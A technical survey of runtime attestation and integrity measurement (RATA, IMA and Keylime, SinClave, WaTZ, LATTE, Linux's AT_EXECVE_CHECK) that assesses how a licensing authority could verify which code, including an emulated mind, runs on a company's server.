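De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon's own design, called RATA, has the hardware record when program memory last changed. The verifier can then learn about the whole period since the last approved update from a single check. They define what the design must achieve as a game between a verifier and an adversary:

1. The verifier chooses a time t₀.
2. The adversary gets full control of the prover's software and may run the attestation function as often as it likes.
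3. At a later time, t_att, the adversary receives a fresh challenge.
4. The adversary wins if it produces a response that the verifier accepts for the approved memory contents, even though the memory differed from them at some moment between t₀ and t_att.

A scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation does not meet this definition because the adversary can change the memory after t₀, restore it, and then answer the challenge honestly.

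The simpler version of RATA needs a clock that software can't alter. A small circuit monitors the signals that accompany every memory write, whether from the processor or another device. When it detects a write to program memory, it records the current time as the last-modification time in a protected location. If software tries to write to that location, the chip resets. The location is part of the memory that the device attests, so the authentication code in the response covers it. The verifier accepts the response only if the authentication code is correct for the approved program and the last-modification time is earlier than t₀.

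Many small devices have no secure clock, so another version uses the verifier's challenges instead. After a change to the program, the circuit waits for the next genuine request and stores its challenge. Suppose the stored challenge is number 17, which the verifier sent at noon and the device answered correctly. If the stored number is still 17 at challenges 18 and 19, the program has not changed since noon. If an intruder then changes the program and restores it, the circuit stores 20 at the next request, and the verifier knows that the program was changed after challenge 19. The device must authenticate requests and reject old numbers, or an intruder could hide the change by submitting challenge 17 again.

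The security proof works by contradiction. Suppose an adversary wins against the version with a clock. The memory changed at some time after t₀, so the circuit recorded a time after t₀. The verifier accepts only an earlier time, so the adversary must have reported a false one. The approved contents that the verifier checks against would then include the false time, while the device's memory contains the true one, which software cannot overwrite. The adversary must therefore have produced a valid authentication code for contents that the memory did not have. That would also break VRASED, the attestation system on which RATA is built, which is proven secure if nobody can forge the authentication code.

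The argument for the version without a clock is similar. After any change, the next genuine request puts a new number in the protected location. Genuine numbers only increase, so an old number can never return. Both proofs assume that the circuit behaves as specified. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon checked this with a program that examines every state the circuit's design can reach. The check took less than a second.

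They built RATA into an open-source version of the MSP430, a simple processor for small devices, and measured its size on a programmable chip. Lookup tables carry out the logic on such a chip, and registers store its state.

| Design | Lookup tables | Registers | Increase over plain processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain processor | 1,849 | 692 | – |
| With VRASED | 1,862 | 698 | 0.7% and 0.9% |
| With VRASED and RATA, using a clock | 1,875 | 702 | 1.4% and 1.4% |
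| With VRASED and RATA, without a clock | 1,919 | 725 | 3.8% and 4.8% |

RATA can also save time when the verifier has already checked the program, because the device then only has to attest the 32-byte location that holds the last-modification time. For a 4-kilobyte program, this was about ten times faster than attesting the whole program.

The recorded times can also show that several devices were in their approved states at the same time. Suppose three devices last changed at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, and the verifier sent its requests at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:05. If all three pass, every device was in its approved state from 9:20 to 10:00. Malware that moved from one to another during that period would have left a later modification time.

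RATA does not transfer easily to the company's server. It assumes that all code runs from one region of memory. A server's kernel constantly loads programs and moves memory pages, so a single last-modification time would keep changing for legitimate reasons. RATA also does not cover invasive tampering with the chip, but it does record ordinary reprogramming through a cable, because the device has to restart afterwards and every restart updates the last-modification time.

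### Evidence from larger systems

Keystone, an open-source system for building enclaves on RISC-V processors, normally hashes an enclave's software once, at launch. *Run-Time Enclave Measurement in the Keystone Framework* (Ciravegna, Bravi and colleagues, 2026) extends Keystone's security monitor, the small privileged program that keeps enclaves apart, so that it can measure an enclave at run time. The monitor pauses the enclave and the main operating system, goes through the enclave's page tables, and hashes every page the enclave is not allowed to write to. It then signs the hash together with the verifier's nonce.

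The test enclave was a small web server with 243 pages, of which 122 were read-only. On average, a launch measurement took 195.62 milliseconds and a run-time measurement took 83.16, which is 57.5 per cent less, mainly because fewer pages were hashed. But the total work goes up, because launch measurement happens once and run-time measurement has to be repeated.

These times come from an emulated processor, and Ciravegna and colleagues warn against reading them as hardware benchmarks. They report 71 milliseconds for a complete attestation on the emulator, which is hard to reconcile with 83 milliseconds for the measurement alone. On a physical test board, a complete attestation took 2.75 seconds. They suggest checking every 1 to 3 seconds on servers and about every 10 seconds on low-power sensors. They accept that the method can miss a change that someone reverses between checks.

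The verifier's request also reaches the monitor through the untrusted operating system, so an operator can tell when each check is about to happen. This violates an assumption behind the d/T calculation. The enclave's isolation still prevents the operator from directly rewriting its code. But if the operator found a fault in the enclave that allowed such changes, they could time the changes to fall between checks.

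*PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) describes a system for TrustZone, which divides an ARM processor into a normal world and a secure world with its own small kernel. The system hashes the secure kernel and its applications as they load, and logs sensitive calls between them. When it intercepts a call, it checks how long ago it last measured the component involved. If more than a set interval has passed, it hashes the component's unchanging parts again and compares the result with the original hash. A mismatch can block the call or raise an alarm.

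On a Raspberry Pi, PDRIMA increased the secure kernel's start-up time by 31.9 per cent, from 285 to 376 milliseconds. Loading an application took 22 to 28 per cent longer with measurement alone, and 35 to 40 per cent longer when the system also compared the hash with a reference value. Mao and Chang don't report the overhead of measuring again, which is the overhead most relevant to the check-to-use gap. Their threat model also excludes TOCTOU attacks. PDRIMA is therefore better evidence that a secure world can detect lasting changes than that it can detect brief ones. A component that makes no intercepted calls may also go unchecked for longer than the set interval.

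PDRIMA's monitor runs inside the kernel it measures, so an intruder who controls that kernel may control the monitor too. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) deals with a similar problem for applications. It puts the measuring code and its records in a protected domain. Even after an attacker has taken over the application, the application can't modify that domain and can enter it only through approved entry points.

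### Why unchanged code can still misbehave

All these methods protect or check memory that is supposed to stay the same. A running program also needs writable memory for its inputs, intermediate results and function return addresses. Ciravegna and colleagues leave writable pages out because their contents differ between runs, so there is no reference value to compare them with. In their small web server, this excluded 121 of the 243 pages.

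Attacks on return addresses and other working data change only this excluded memory, so the hash of the code stays correct. For example, if the emulator stores the name of the file it should open in this memory, changing the name makes the approved code open another file. Bratus and colleagues acknowledge that their traps miss attacks that redirect unchanged code and malicious input that a program passes as a command to a more trusted system.

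To protect some writable data, Bratus and colleagues suggest that programmers mark data that should not change after a certain phase, such as settings the program reads once at the start, and have the hardware trap any later write. This would work for the name of the emulator's file, but not for working memory that has to change as the emulator runs.

Checking what a program does with its working memory requires evidence about its execution, and that evidence depends on the code staying the same. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that several systems for recording a program's execution path rely on extra instructions in the program. An intruder who removed those instructions unnoticed could falsify the record, so these systems also attest the code. When the researchers combined RATA with one such system, the device no longer had to hash the whole program for every recorded run,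 because the last-modification time showed that the code had not changed.

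## Measuring code that is loaded later

The server can run additional code even if the approved code stays unchanged. Over several months it may load a shared library that the emulator needs for the first time, a plug-in that an administrator switches on, a container (a program packaged with the files it depends on) or a security update. The launch digest stays the same in each case, so the authority learns nothing about the new code.

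*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all applications load data, libraries or settings while they run. The Apache web server, for example, loads only the modules that its configuration names, so two copies with the same launch measurement can run different code.

### Three ways to cover later code

The simplest solution is to put everything in the launch image, so that one digest covers every file the machine will use. Gregor and colleagues describe the drawbacks. A program that includes all its libraries is larger and slower to start, duplicates code that programs could have shared, and can have compatibility problems. A Python developer has to package the interpreter with every library, which takes a lot of engineering if one is as complex as the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Changing any file also changes the digest.

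Another solution is a measured loader. The launch image contains a loading program and a manifest, a list of the hashes of the files it may load. The loader hashes each file and refuses any that isn't on the list. The launch digest covers both the loader and the manifest, so a verifier who recognises the digest knows which files could be running, even months after launch, but not which ones are.

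*Parma* (2023) describes a more elaborate kind of manifest for containers. Without this manifest, the launch report would identify only the virtual machine's operating system, the container runtime and the guest agent, which carries out operations on containers. Parma also ties the report to an execution policy, and the agent checks each operation against this policy before carrying it out. The policy's decisions can depend on a record of earlier operations. The policy fixes every possible change to that record, so a verifier can work out in advance what it permits. Someone still has to read the policy and decide whether those permissions are acceptable.

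The remaining option is to let new files load and keep a record of them. The kernel hashes each file, adds the hash to a log and extends a register with it, and the verifier evaluates the file afterwards. This needs a register that software can extend after launch. TPMs and TDX have such registers, but SEV-SNP doesn't. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) provides them with a virtual TPM inside the protected virtual machine.

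### How Linux logs new files

The Linux kernel has a built-in system for this, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which Mao and Chang trace to a 2004 proposal. According to IMA Documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, it measures a file in three steps:

1. The kernel checks whether a rule in the IMA policy applies to the file and to what a program is about to do with it.
2. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents.
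3. If IMA has not already logged this measurement, the kernel appends it to the log and extends a TPM register, usually number 10.

The log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which connects the log to the measured boot.

The policy determines what triggers a measurement. A typical policy covers running a program, mapping a file into memory as executable code (which is how shared libraries load), and loading a kernel module. A policy can also cover ordinary reads, and IMA would need such a rule to measure a mind file or a model's weights. IMA Documentation's *IMA Policy* advises against measuring files that change often, such as logs and databases, because the TPM is slow and each change can add an entry.

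The log is ordinary data, and the register protects it in the same way that it protects the boot log. Unlike with the boot log, however, IMA may add entries while the verifier is collecting the evidence. IMA Documentation's *IMA Event Log* explains that the kernel always writes the log entry before it extends the register, so the log may be ahead of the register but never behind it.

The toy rule from measured boot (triple the old value, add the measurement and keep the last two digits) shows how the verifier handles a log with more entries than the quote covers. Suppose the register stands at 50, and two programs with measurements 20 and 33 start. The register goes to 70 (150 + 20 = 170) and then to 43 (210 + 33 = 243). If the TPM signs a quote between the two updates, the quote contains 70 but the log already has both entries. The verifier starts from 50, reaches 70 after the first entry,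 and leaves the second for the next check, which can start from 70. If someone had deleted the first entry, the replay would give 83 (150 + 33 = 183), which matches neither register value.

Starting each check where the last one stopped saves a lot of work. A boot log may have about 50 entries, whereas IMA's log typically has about 5,000 soon after start-up and can grow to 100,000, or 30 megabytes at roughly 300 bytes per entry.

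IMA also flags some measurements as unreliable. If one program can write to a file while another is reading it, the contents may change during or just after hashing. In that case, IMA logs a hash of all zeros and extends the register with all ones. The verifier must then decide how far to trust the entries that follow.

IMA logs an unchanged file only once per boot by default, so that the log doesn't grow each time a common program runs. If the file changes, IMA measures it again before the next use, but the Linux-IMA Wiki notes that this works only if the file system keeps a version number for each file. An entry therefore shows that the machine has loaded the file at least once since boot, but not how often or how recently it used the file, or whether the file's code is still in memory.

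IMA does not measure changes to memory after a file has loaded. Mao and Chang add that IMA and its many extensions, including those for containers, rely on a correct kernel. An intruder who takes over the kernel can stop it from logging anything new, but the entries made before the takeover stay in the register.

IMA can enforce rules as well as record events. In this mode, called appraisal, the kernel compares each file with a stored hash or checks its signature, and denies access if the check fails. The kernel then acts as a measured loader. Appraisal produces no evidence for a remote verifier, so the authority would need the launch measurement to show that the approved kernel was running with appraisal enabled.

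### Keylime and continuous attestation

Keylime is a TPM-based system that collects IMA's evidence from many machines. It has an agent on each machine and a central verifier, and by default it starts a new attestation every two seconds. The agent answers each challenge with a quote, the boot log and IMA's log. The verifier then compares the logged files with a runtime policy, which in its basic form lists the accepted hashes for each file. In an example from Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, someone runs a script that isn't on the list, and Keylime marks the machine as failed even though the other 781 entries are good.

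Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues tested this arrangement in a cloud that rents out whole physical servers. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), they ran a script that was not on the customer's list. Keylime detected it in under one second and then revoked the server's network key. Within about three seconds of the violation, the other servers had cut off their connections to that server.

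They also looked for a slowdown by compiling the Linux kernel, which involves opening many files and running many programs, while IMA measured every file that the administrator's account executed or read. They found no noticeable overhead. The servers in these tests had no hardware TPM, so the researchers simulated one in software and added delays based on measurements from another machine.

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues call this continuous attestation. The reporting is continuous, but every hash in the report dates from when the machine loaded or read the file. Keylime's *Attestation Security* lists only boot logs, IMA logs and TPM registers as supported evidence. *TPM-Attest* (2026), which compares Keylime with anti-cheat software for computer games, notes that Keylime does not inspect memory at run time. Keylime would therefore miss a change to the emulator's code in memory, however often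 it checked.

With files, however, Keylime can detect very brief events. An unlisted program that runs for a fifth of a second between two checks still leaves an entry if IMA's policy covers it, and nobody can remove that entry from the register without resetting the TPM. More frequent checks only shorten the time before the verifier detects the program.

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues argue that load-time evidence can support runtime security indirectly. Most protections against attacks on running programs are part of the kernel, an application or a library. IMA's log can therefore show that the machine loaded those protections, but not whether they worked.

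The log's value also depends on IMA's policy. Keylime's demonstration policy leaves out temporary files and the file system that containers commonly use, with a comment that users "almost always want to ignore" containers. Under that policy, the log has no entries for programs in a container's own files, and the missing entries don't look suspicious. The authority would therefore have to approve the IMA policy as well as the list of hashes.

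### Updates and missing entries

As with boot measurements, the list of accepted hashes has to change when software is updated. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 case study of Keylime by Ruffin and colleagues. The study found that unexpected operating-system updates made uncompromised machines fail attestation, and it identified five weaknesses through which an attacker's activity could escape IMA-based detection. According to Sasaki and colleagues, generating policies dynamically mitigates these problems, but verification still relies on continuous online monitoring.

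Some false alarms occur because a machine installs an updated library before the verifier has its hash. Keylime then can't distinguish the library from an intruder's program. Keylime's tools can build a list of hashes from a software repository, so the verifier can obtain the new hashes before any machine installs the update.

Installing a package can also change settings and other files on the machine in ways the verifier may not be able to predict. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) deals with this by placing a trusted repository between the machines and the usual source of software. This repository rewrites packages so that installing them always has the same effect. This worked for 99.76 per cent of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories.

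Digital signatures would make updates even easier but, as with secure boot, would also allow older signed versions. According to Keylime's documentation, signatures, unlike hashes, do not protect against files being renamed.

Even hashes give limited protection against older versions, because IMA logs each version of a file only once. Wang (2025), a researcher at the University of Illinois, raised this with the kernel's developers after testing Keylime. If a server runs version 1 of a program, then installs and runs version 2 to fix a security fault, the log contains both versions. If the server later goes back to version 1 at the same location, the log doesn't change, so the verifier can't tell that the server is running the faulty version again.

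Removing version 1 from the list of accepted hashes doesn't solve the problem. If the verifier rechecks the whole log, every server that ran version 1 before the update will fail the check. If it checks only new entries, it won't detect a return to version 1. A restart clears the log, so any later use of version 1 produces a new entry.

Keylime can ignore files in certain directories, but the IMA log it checks may show only where a file first ran. Wang found that IMA doesn't log a file again when someone moves it within the same file system. Wang also reported that scripts passed to an interpreter can go unmeasured. Mimi Zohar, who maintains IMA, replied that developers had discussed measuring files again after a set period, but that nobody had submitted code for it.

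Sasaki and colleagues' system hashes a program more than once. It is designed for applications that run only partly inside an enclave, where an altered program outside might send instructions to a genuine enclave. When the outside program calls the enclave, a trusted background process hashes the program's code and includes the result in a fresh TPM quote. In their prototype, setting up a connection took a median of 1.3 seconds, compared with under 3 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. The system still assumes that nobody can modify the kernel after boot.

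### Two enclaves with the same measurement

Gregor and colleagues show that a launch quote may not identify the application in an enclave if the application's code is loaded later. They studied SCONE and SGX-LKL, two systems that run ordinary applications in SGX enclaves. In SCONE, all Python programs that use the same interpreter have the same launch measurement, because the measurement doesn't cover the file system. In SGX-LKL, two different applications have the same measurement if they use the same version of SGX-LKL.

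Both systems withhold a user's secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk, until the enclave passes attestation. But the machine's operator can start the same approved interpreter with a different program. The quote is still genuine and the measurement is still correct, so the user's verifier cannot detect the difference.

The failure also affects the encrypted connection. As with SEV-SNP, the software inside the enclave writes the hash of the enclave's public key into a free field of the report, so an operator's program can supply the operator's own key instead. The user then sends the secrets to the operator over a connection that seems to end inside the approved enclave, and the operator never has to break into the enclave or defeat its hardware. Gregor and colleagues demonstrated this in both systems with Python and in SCONE with Node.js, which runs JavaScript.

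The user's configuration could go in the launch image, but the image isn't secret and the configuration often is. An enclave could also record in the report's free field that nobody has configured it yet, but an operator's program could record the same thing.

Their remedy, SinClave, gives each enclave its own launch measurement:

1. Before the enclave starts, the verifier generates a token that it will accept only once.
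2. The host adds a page to the enclave that contains the token and the verifier's cryptographic identity. The processor measures this page with the rest.
3. The enclave starts and connects to the verifier named on the page. It accepts configuration from nobody else.
4. The verifier calculates what the measurement should be with that token and identity. If the quote matches and the token is unused, the verifier sends the configuration and secrets.

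An operator can't configure the enclave without naming a different verifier on the page, which changes the measurement and causes the user's verifier to reject the quote. The enclave's code does not change, so developers can still distribute one version to everyone.

The verifier can avoid hashing the whole enclave each time because SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and carries a short internal state from one to the next. The verifier can save the state at the end of the common part and continue from there with the new page. Completing the measurement this way took 32 microseconds in the tests. Fetching the page added about 26 milliseconds to each start, mostly for the verifier's database and access checks. Compared with unmodified SCONE, total running time rose by 1.03 per cent for a simple Python program, 2.49 per cent for image classification and 13.2 per cent for training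 a small neural network.

The unique measurement shows who configured the enclave, but not which files the enclave loaded afterwards. The configuration has to cover those files. In SCONE, it includes the expected state of the file system, and the measured runtime checks files against that state. SinClave therefore gives a measured loader its manifest after launch without letting the operator replace the manifest.

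### Which choice works for the licence

Gregor and colleagues assume that the user is honest and the machine's operator is not. The licensed company is both the user and the operator, so the authority would have to take over the user's role by running the verifier, issuing the tokens and supplying the list of files that the emulator may load.

| Choice | If the company adds an unapproved file | What an update requires |
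|---|---|---|
| Everything in the launch image | The launch digest changes | A new reference value and a restart of the virtual machine |
| Manifest in the launch image | The loader refuses the file | A new manifest, a new reference value and a restart of the virtual machine |
| Manifest supplied by the authority | The loader refuses the file | A new manifest and a restart of the affected programs |
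| Log for the verifier | The file runs, and the log shows it afterwards | New hashes before installation, and a restart of the machine to retire an old version |

The log alone gives the weakest protection against the company. It might deter a company that fears losing its licence, but if the harm is that an unlicensed mind runs at all, the authority finds out too late to prevent it. A restart also resets the register, so a later quote can't show what ran before. On a protected virtual machine, any virtual TPM that holds the log must be inside the protected part, because the company could choose the register values if its host software provided the TPM.

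Putting everything in the launch image is safest, provided the image cannot load anything else, because it doesn't rely on later decisions by a loader or a verifier. But even a minor library update would then require stopping the whole virtual machine, including the emulated mind running in it.

A manifest supplied by the authority is probably the best compromise. The launch digest covers the loader and identifies the authority as the only source of manifests, so the company can't approve its own files. The authority can withdraw a faulty version by leaving it off the next manifest, and the loader then won't start it again. Copies already in memory keep running until someone stops them. Under any of these arrangements, the company has to restart the emulator to update the emulator's own code.

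The authority must also prevent the company from reusing an old manifest. The company controls the manifests kept on disk, and the signature on an old one remains valid. The loader would therefore have to fetch the current manifest from the authority at each start and report which one it was using. With TDX, the loader could extend a register with the manifest's hash. With SEV-SNP, it would have to put the hash in the report's free field. The authority could rely on that field only if the approved loader controlled what went into it and had not allowed other code to run that could request its own reports.

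## Interpreters and programs that arrive as data

Suppose the emulator's virtual machine contains a Python script for deleting old files. If an administrator runs the script directly, the kernel reads in its first line that the script needs the Python interpreter, and starts Python with the script. Under a typical policy, IMA (the kernel system that logs a hash of each new file) then records both files. If the administrator instead starts Python and gives it the script's name, the kernel executes only Python, which opens the script as an ordinary file. IMA's log may then show only the interpreter, although the same code runs in both cases.

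In February 2025, Wang told the Linux kernel's developers that the underlying problem was distinguishing code from data. IMA could measure every file a program reads, but Wang suspected that the overhead would be unbearable. The only reasonable solution Wang could think of was for interpreters to report to IMA which files they treat as code. The kernel had already gained a way to do this, which its change log shows was merged on 23 January 2025 for version 6.14.

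### How an interpreter checks a script

Salaün (2024), who wrote most of the patches, explains that running a script directly and passing it to its interpreter should have the same result. The patches add the flag AT_EXECVE_CHECK to a system call that starts programs. With this flag, the kernel does all the checks it would do before running a file, but doesn't run the file. It checks the file's permissions, whether the file system allows execution, and the rules of any security modules.

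Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how an interpreter should use the flag. With IMA switched on, the sequence is:

1. The interpreter opens the script.
2. It passes the open file to the kernel with AT_EXECVE_CHECK. If it passed only the file's name, someone could put a different file under that name before the interpreter read it.
3. The kernel makes its checks and returns the result. A patch by Zohar (2024) connects IMA to this step, so that IMA can also hash the script and log it.
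4. The interpreter reads two security bits, which are settings attached to its process, to determine whether it must obey the result.
5. If it may continue, it reads the script and runs it.

One bit, SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE, means the interpreter should run only files that pass the check. The other, SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, means it should refuse commands that don't come from a file, such as those a user types.

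| Restrict files | Deny interactive commands | What the interpreter should do | Where this is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Run everything (the default) | Systems that trust everyone, or that are preparing for stricter settings |
| On | Off | Run only files that pass, but accept typed commands | Trusted users who might run a malicious script by mistake |
| Off | On | Run any script file, but refuse typed commands | Services whose scripts another mechanism already verifies |
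| On | On | Run only files that pass, and refuse typed commands | Services with trusted code and untrusted users |

The interpreter should make the check even when both bits are off. This helps attestation because IMA can then log the script for a remote verifier, even if nothing on the machine would have blocked it.

Some programs reach an interpreter without being in a file that the kernel can check. Another program may send the code directly, or a user may type it or include it in the command that starts the interpreter. Salaün recommends that secure systems forbid all three methods, because there is no reliable way to tell where the code came from.

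The kernel can't force an interpreter to make the check, because it can't determine whether a program that opens a file will execute the contents or display them. Developers therefore have to add the check to each interpreter separately, and it must also cover any modules that a script imports. According to Salaün, CLIP OS, a security-hardened version of Linux, has used the original form of the idea for more than a decade, with patches for Bash, Perl, Python and Java.

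The authority can at least find out whether an interpreter makes the check, because changing the interpreter changes its hash. It could approve only interpreters that make the check. The virtual machine's approved start-up program could also set the two bits and lock them, so the company couldn't switch them off later. The reasoning from measured boot then extends to scripts, because the approved kernel measures the interpreter and the approved interpreter has the kernel measure the script.

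The kernel documentation suggests that a JavaScript engine in a web browser doesn't need the check, because the browser's sandbox should already prevent scripts from harming the user's system. This exception is reasonable if the aim is to protect the computer, but it would be wrong for the licence, which restricts which programs may run at all. A sandboxed interpreter could run an unlicensed mind without harming the computer.

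### Changes after the check, and missing context

A script can change after the kernel has checked it but before the interpreter reads it. When the kernel runs a program directly, it blocks writes to the file during this interval, but it does not do so for a script passed to an interpreter. Salaün (2025) proposed a flag, O_DENY_WRITE, that would let the interpreter block writes from the moment it opened the script.

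Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file-system layer, rejected the proposal, arguing that a program could use the flag to make arbitrary files unwritable, which would probably break other software, and that the interpreters should solve the problem themselves. Salaün agreed that the flag was not a good approach, but asked how an interpreter could get the same guarantee. Copying the script into memory isn't enough, because the kernel checks the file, not the copy. Another developer, Aleksa Sarai, suggested a private memory mapping of the file, but Andy Lutomirski tested this and found that later writes to the file still appeared in the mapping. Sarai also pointed out that systems with strict requirements would probably avoid the problem by keeping their scripts on storage that can't change, such as a disk protected by dm-verity.

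IMA reveals some of these changes, because it flags a file as unreliable if one program can write to it while another is reading it. Sassu (2025) found that this misses files that are already open for writing when the interpreter makes its check. IMA doesn't check for existing writers then, because it was designed on the assumption that the kernel has already blocked them, as it does in direct execution. IMA would therefore not record a change made just after the measurement, and remote attestation would succeed. Sassu proposed that IMA also check for writers at this point.

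Lutomirski's more basic objection was that the check doesn't include what the interpreter will do with the file. A harmless Python script might do something quite different if the Bash interpreter ran it. Lutomirski would prefer a system call that takes the file together with detailed information about its intended use. He compared the problem to attacks on language models. A program might display an image, shrink it, read text in it, or follow that text as instructions. These uses have very different consequences, and a general permission to use the image wouldn't distinguish between them.

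The same applies to the licence. The authority can tell from a mind file's hash what the mind will do only if it also knows which emulator reads the file. A log that lists an emulator and a mind file as separate entries doesn't prove that the emulator read that file.

In late 2025, developers extended the check to Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a Linux security module that can allow or refuse a file according to properties such as whether it comes from a verified disk. Huang (2025) explained that IPE could apply its policy to an interpreter but not to the scripts the interpreter ran. Huang's patches make IPE evaluate a script whenever an interpreter uses AT_EXECVE_CHECK, but they have no effect on interpreters that don't make the check. Wu (2025) submitted the patches for Linux 6.19 on 2 December, Torvalds (2025) merged them the next day, and they are still listed in the kernel's history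 at a test release of version 7.2. Like IMA's appraisal mode, IPE produces no evidence for a remote verifier, so the authority would again depend on the launch measurement.

### When a runtime measures its payload

In some enclaves, a runtime hashes the program it loads and runs. The verifier first attests the runtime, then relies on it to report the program's hash. This is called nested attestation.

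*WaTZ* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind for Arm's TrustZone, which has no built-in attestation. It runs programs in WebAssembly, a compact code format that many programming languages can be compiled to. Software in the normal world puts the program in a shared buffer. The WaTZ runtime copies it into secure memory, hashes it there and starts it. Normal-world software can't change the copy after the runtime hashes it, so WaTZ avoids the gap that affects scripts.

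When the payload requests evidence, a service in the secure kernel signs the payload's hash, the version of WaTZ, and a value that ties the evidence to the current connection. The verifier gets no hash of the runtime, so it relies on secure boot to start only genuine software and uses the version number to detect an outdated runtime. Ménétrey and colleagues suggest adding measured boot, which would give the verifier hashes of the components that started before the payload.

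In tests of WaTZ on a development board costing about 100 dollars, hashing took only 4 per cent of the start-up time for payloads of 1 to 9 megabytes. A complete attestation took about 1.6 seconds, mostly because of public-key cryptography. A set of numerical programs ran 1.34 times slower as WebAssembly than as native code, both inside and outside the secure world.

In one test, the payload was a small neural-network program that received its training data after attestation, so its hash would have been the same with any other training data. The secure world could use only 27 megabytes of memory, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with a large AI model.

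Nested attestation works only if the payload can't alter the runtime. WebAssembly runs each payload in a sandbox that keeps it out of the rest of memory. Ménétrey and colleagues checked their attestation protocol with a formal analysis tool and found no attacks, but the analysis didn't cover the sandbox. They acknowledge that an unknown fault in the sandbox could let a payload leak data or run arbitrary code.

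Xu, Xiang and colleagues explain in *LATTE* (2025) that if a malicious payload used such a fault to take control of the runtime, the enclave's launch measurement wouldn't change. The compromised runtime could then report the approved hash for any payload, and a user who relied on the report might send private data to the enclave. They cite a real fault in a popular WebAssembly runtime that gave payloads access to memory outside their sandbox. SinClave deals with a case in which the operator needs no fault, because the unaltered interpreter will run any program the operator gives it.

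To prevent such attacks, Xu and colleagues put the payload's hash in the enclave's launch image and have the runtime refuse any other payload. In simplified form, if R is the runtime, P the payload and H a hash function, the launch measurement becomes:

M = H(R ‖ H(P))

The processor calculates M before any payload runs, so a malicious payload can't make its enclave look like one built for the approved payload. The verifier checks that H(P) is the approved hash and that M matches the expected measurement of an approved runtime with H(P) built in.

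The verifier can calculate the measurement for any combination of runtime and payload from a saved hash state for the runtime and the hash of the payload. With three approved runtimes and four approved payloads, it needs only seven stored values to cover all 12 possible measurements. Updating one runtime changes only one of those values. Xu and colleagues built versions for Intel's SGX and for Penglai, an enclave system for RISC-V processors.

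They assume that approved payloads don't attack the runtime. This is weaker than assuming a perfect sandbox, but someone still has to examine each payload before approving it. They also note that a user with several payloads could build in a loader that fetches the others after attestation, but would then have to trust that loader to check whatever it fetched.

### Sharing an interpreter with untrusted code

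The problem is harder when the measuring code and the untrusted program run in the same interpreter. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records how a neural network was trained, for a verifier who doesn't trust the trainer. Parts of the system are Python functions that run in the trainer's own process, because moving the training data structures elsewhere or re-encoding them would add overhead. But Python code can replace other code's functions in the same process or change the values they use, so the trainer's code could interfere with the recording.

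Liu and Sharma therefore protect, or "seal", six kinds of Python state:

- **Function code:** the system hashes each function's compiled code and checks it again at every call.
- **Surrounding values:** it copies the global variables, default values and modules that each function uses.
- **Source code:** it rejects functions that use certain features, such as running a piece of text as code.
- **Compiled instructions:** it rejects functions whose compiled code changes global state or imports modules.
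- **Imported modules:** it seals functions from other modules too, and must be the first to import those modules.
- **Functions compiled while running:** it has these compiled itself and seals the result.

They call this a "best-effort" mechanism, meant to catch attempts to modify their own functions rather than to contain arbitrary programs. For stronger protection, they suggest replacing these functions with a system that produces a cryptographic proof of each computation. If the licensed emulator ran plug-ins in the same interpreter as its measuring code, the authority would face the same weakness, and a correct hash for each file wouldn't rule out interference between them.

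### What the hash of a universal interpreter leaves open

Python is a universal interpreter, meaning that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. Alan Turing described the first universal machine in 1936. For every program p and input x, such a machine U gives the same result as running p directly:

U(p, x) = p(x)

The hash of a universal interpreter U is the same for every program p that it reads as data. A verifier who knows only that hash can't rule out any computation that the machine has enough time and memory to run.

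Measuring p as well removes this uncertainty unless p is also an interpreter. Many ordinary programs are, including spreadsheets that run macros and document viewers that run scripts embedded in documents. The authority could approve such a program without realising that its input can contain another program.

Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general tool can determine what a program will do by reading its code. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on the results a program gives for each input, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

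The proof uses Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop:

1. Suppose a tool could decide some property. Assume that a program that never gives any result lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program A that has the property.
3. Take any program M and input w. Build a new program T that first runs M on w, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like A.
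4. If M stops on w, T gives the same results as A, so it has the property. If M never stops, T never gives a result, so it lacks the property.
5. The tool's answer for T would therefore reveal whether M stops on w. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this in every case, so the tool can't exist.

Two programs might give the same results while only one of them runs a second mind, so running a second mind isn't strictly a property of a program's results. A similar construction still shows that no tool can decide for every program whether it will ever start one. Suppose a program searches for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation and starts a second mind only if it finds one. Predicting whether it will start the mind requires deciding whether the equation has a solution, and mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do that for every such equation.

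These results rule out any single method that always gives the right answer, but not a proof that one particular emulator is safe. The authority also has several other options.

**Exact allowlists** avoid the problem because a file's hash depends on its bytes, not its behaviour. Experts can spend months examining one emulator, and the authority can then approve only that version. But the authority must reject every other version until someone has examined it, even if the only difference is a harmless correction.

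Restricted languages make some questions decidable by limiting what programs can express. If a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it eventually stops. Liu and Sharma similarly restrict the calculation that updates a neural network. Their system exports the calculation as a program with no access to outside state and measures the program's size. Without a size limit, a trainer could hide the training data inside the program and claim that the network had learned from something else.

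An automatic checker can also accept only programs it can prove safe. It will reject some harmless programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker doesn't have to be right about every program.

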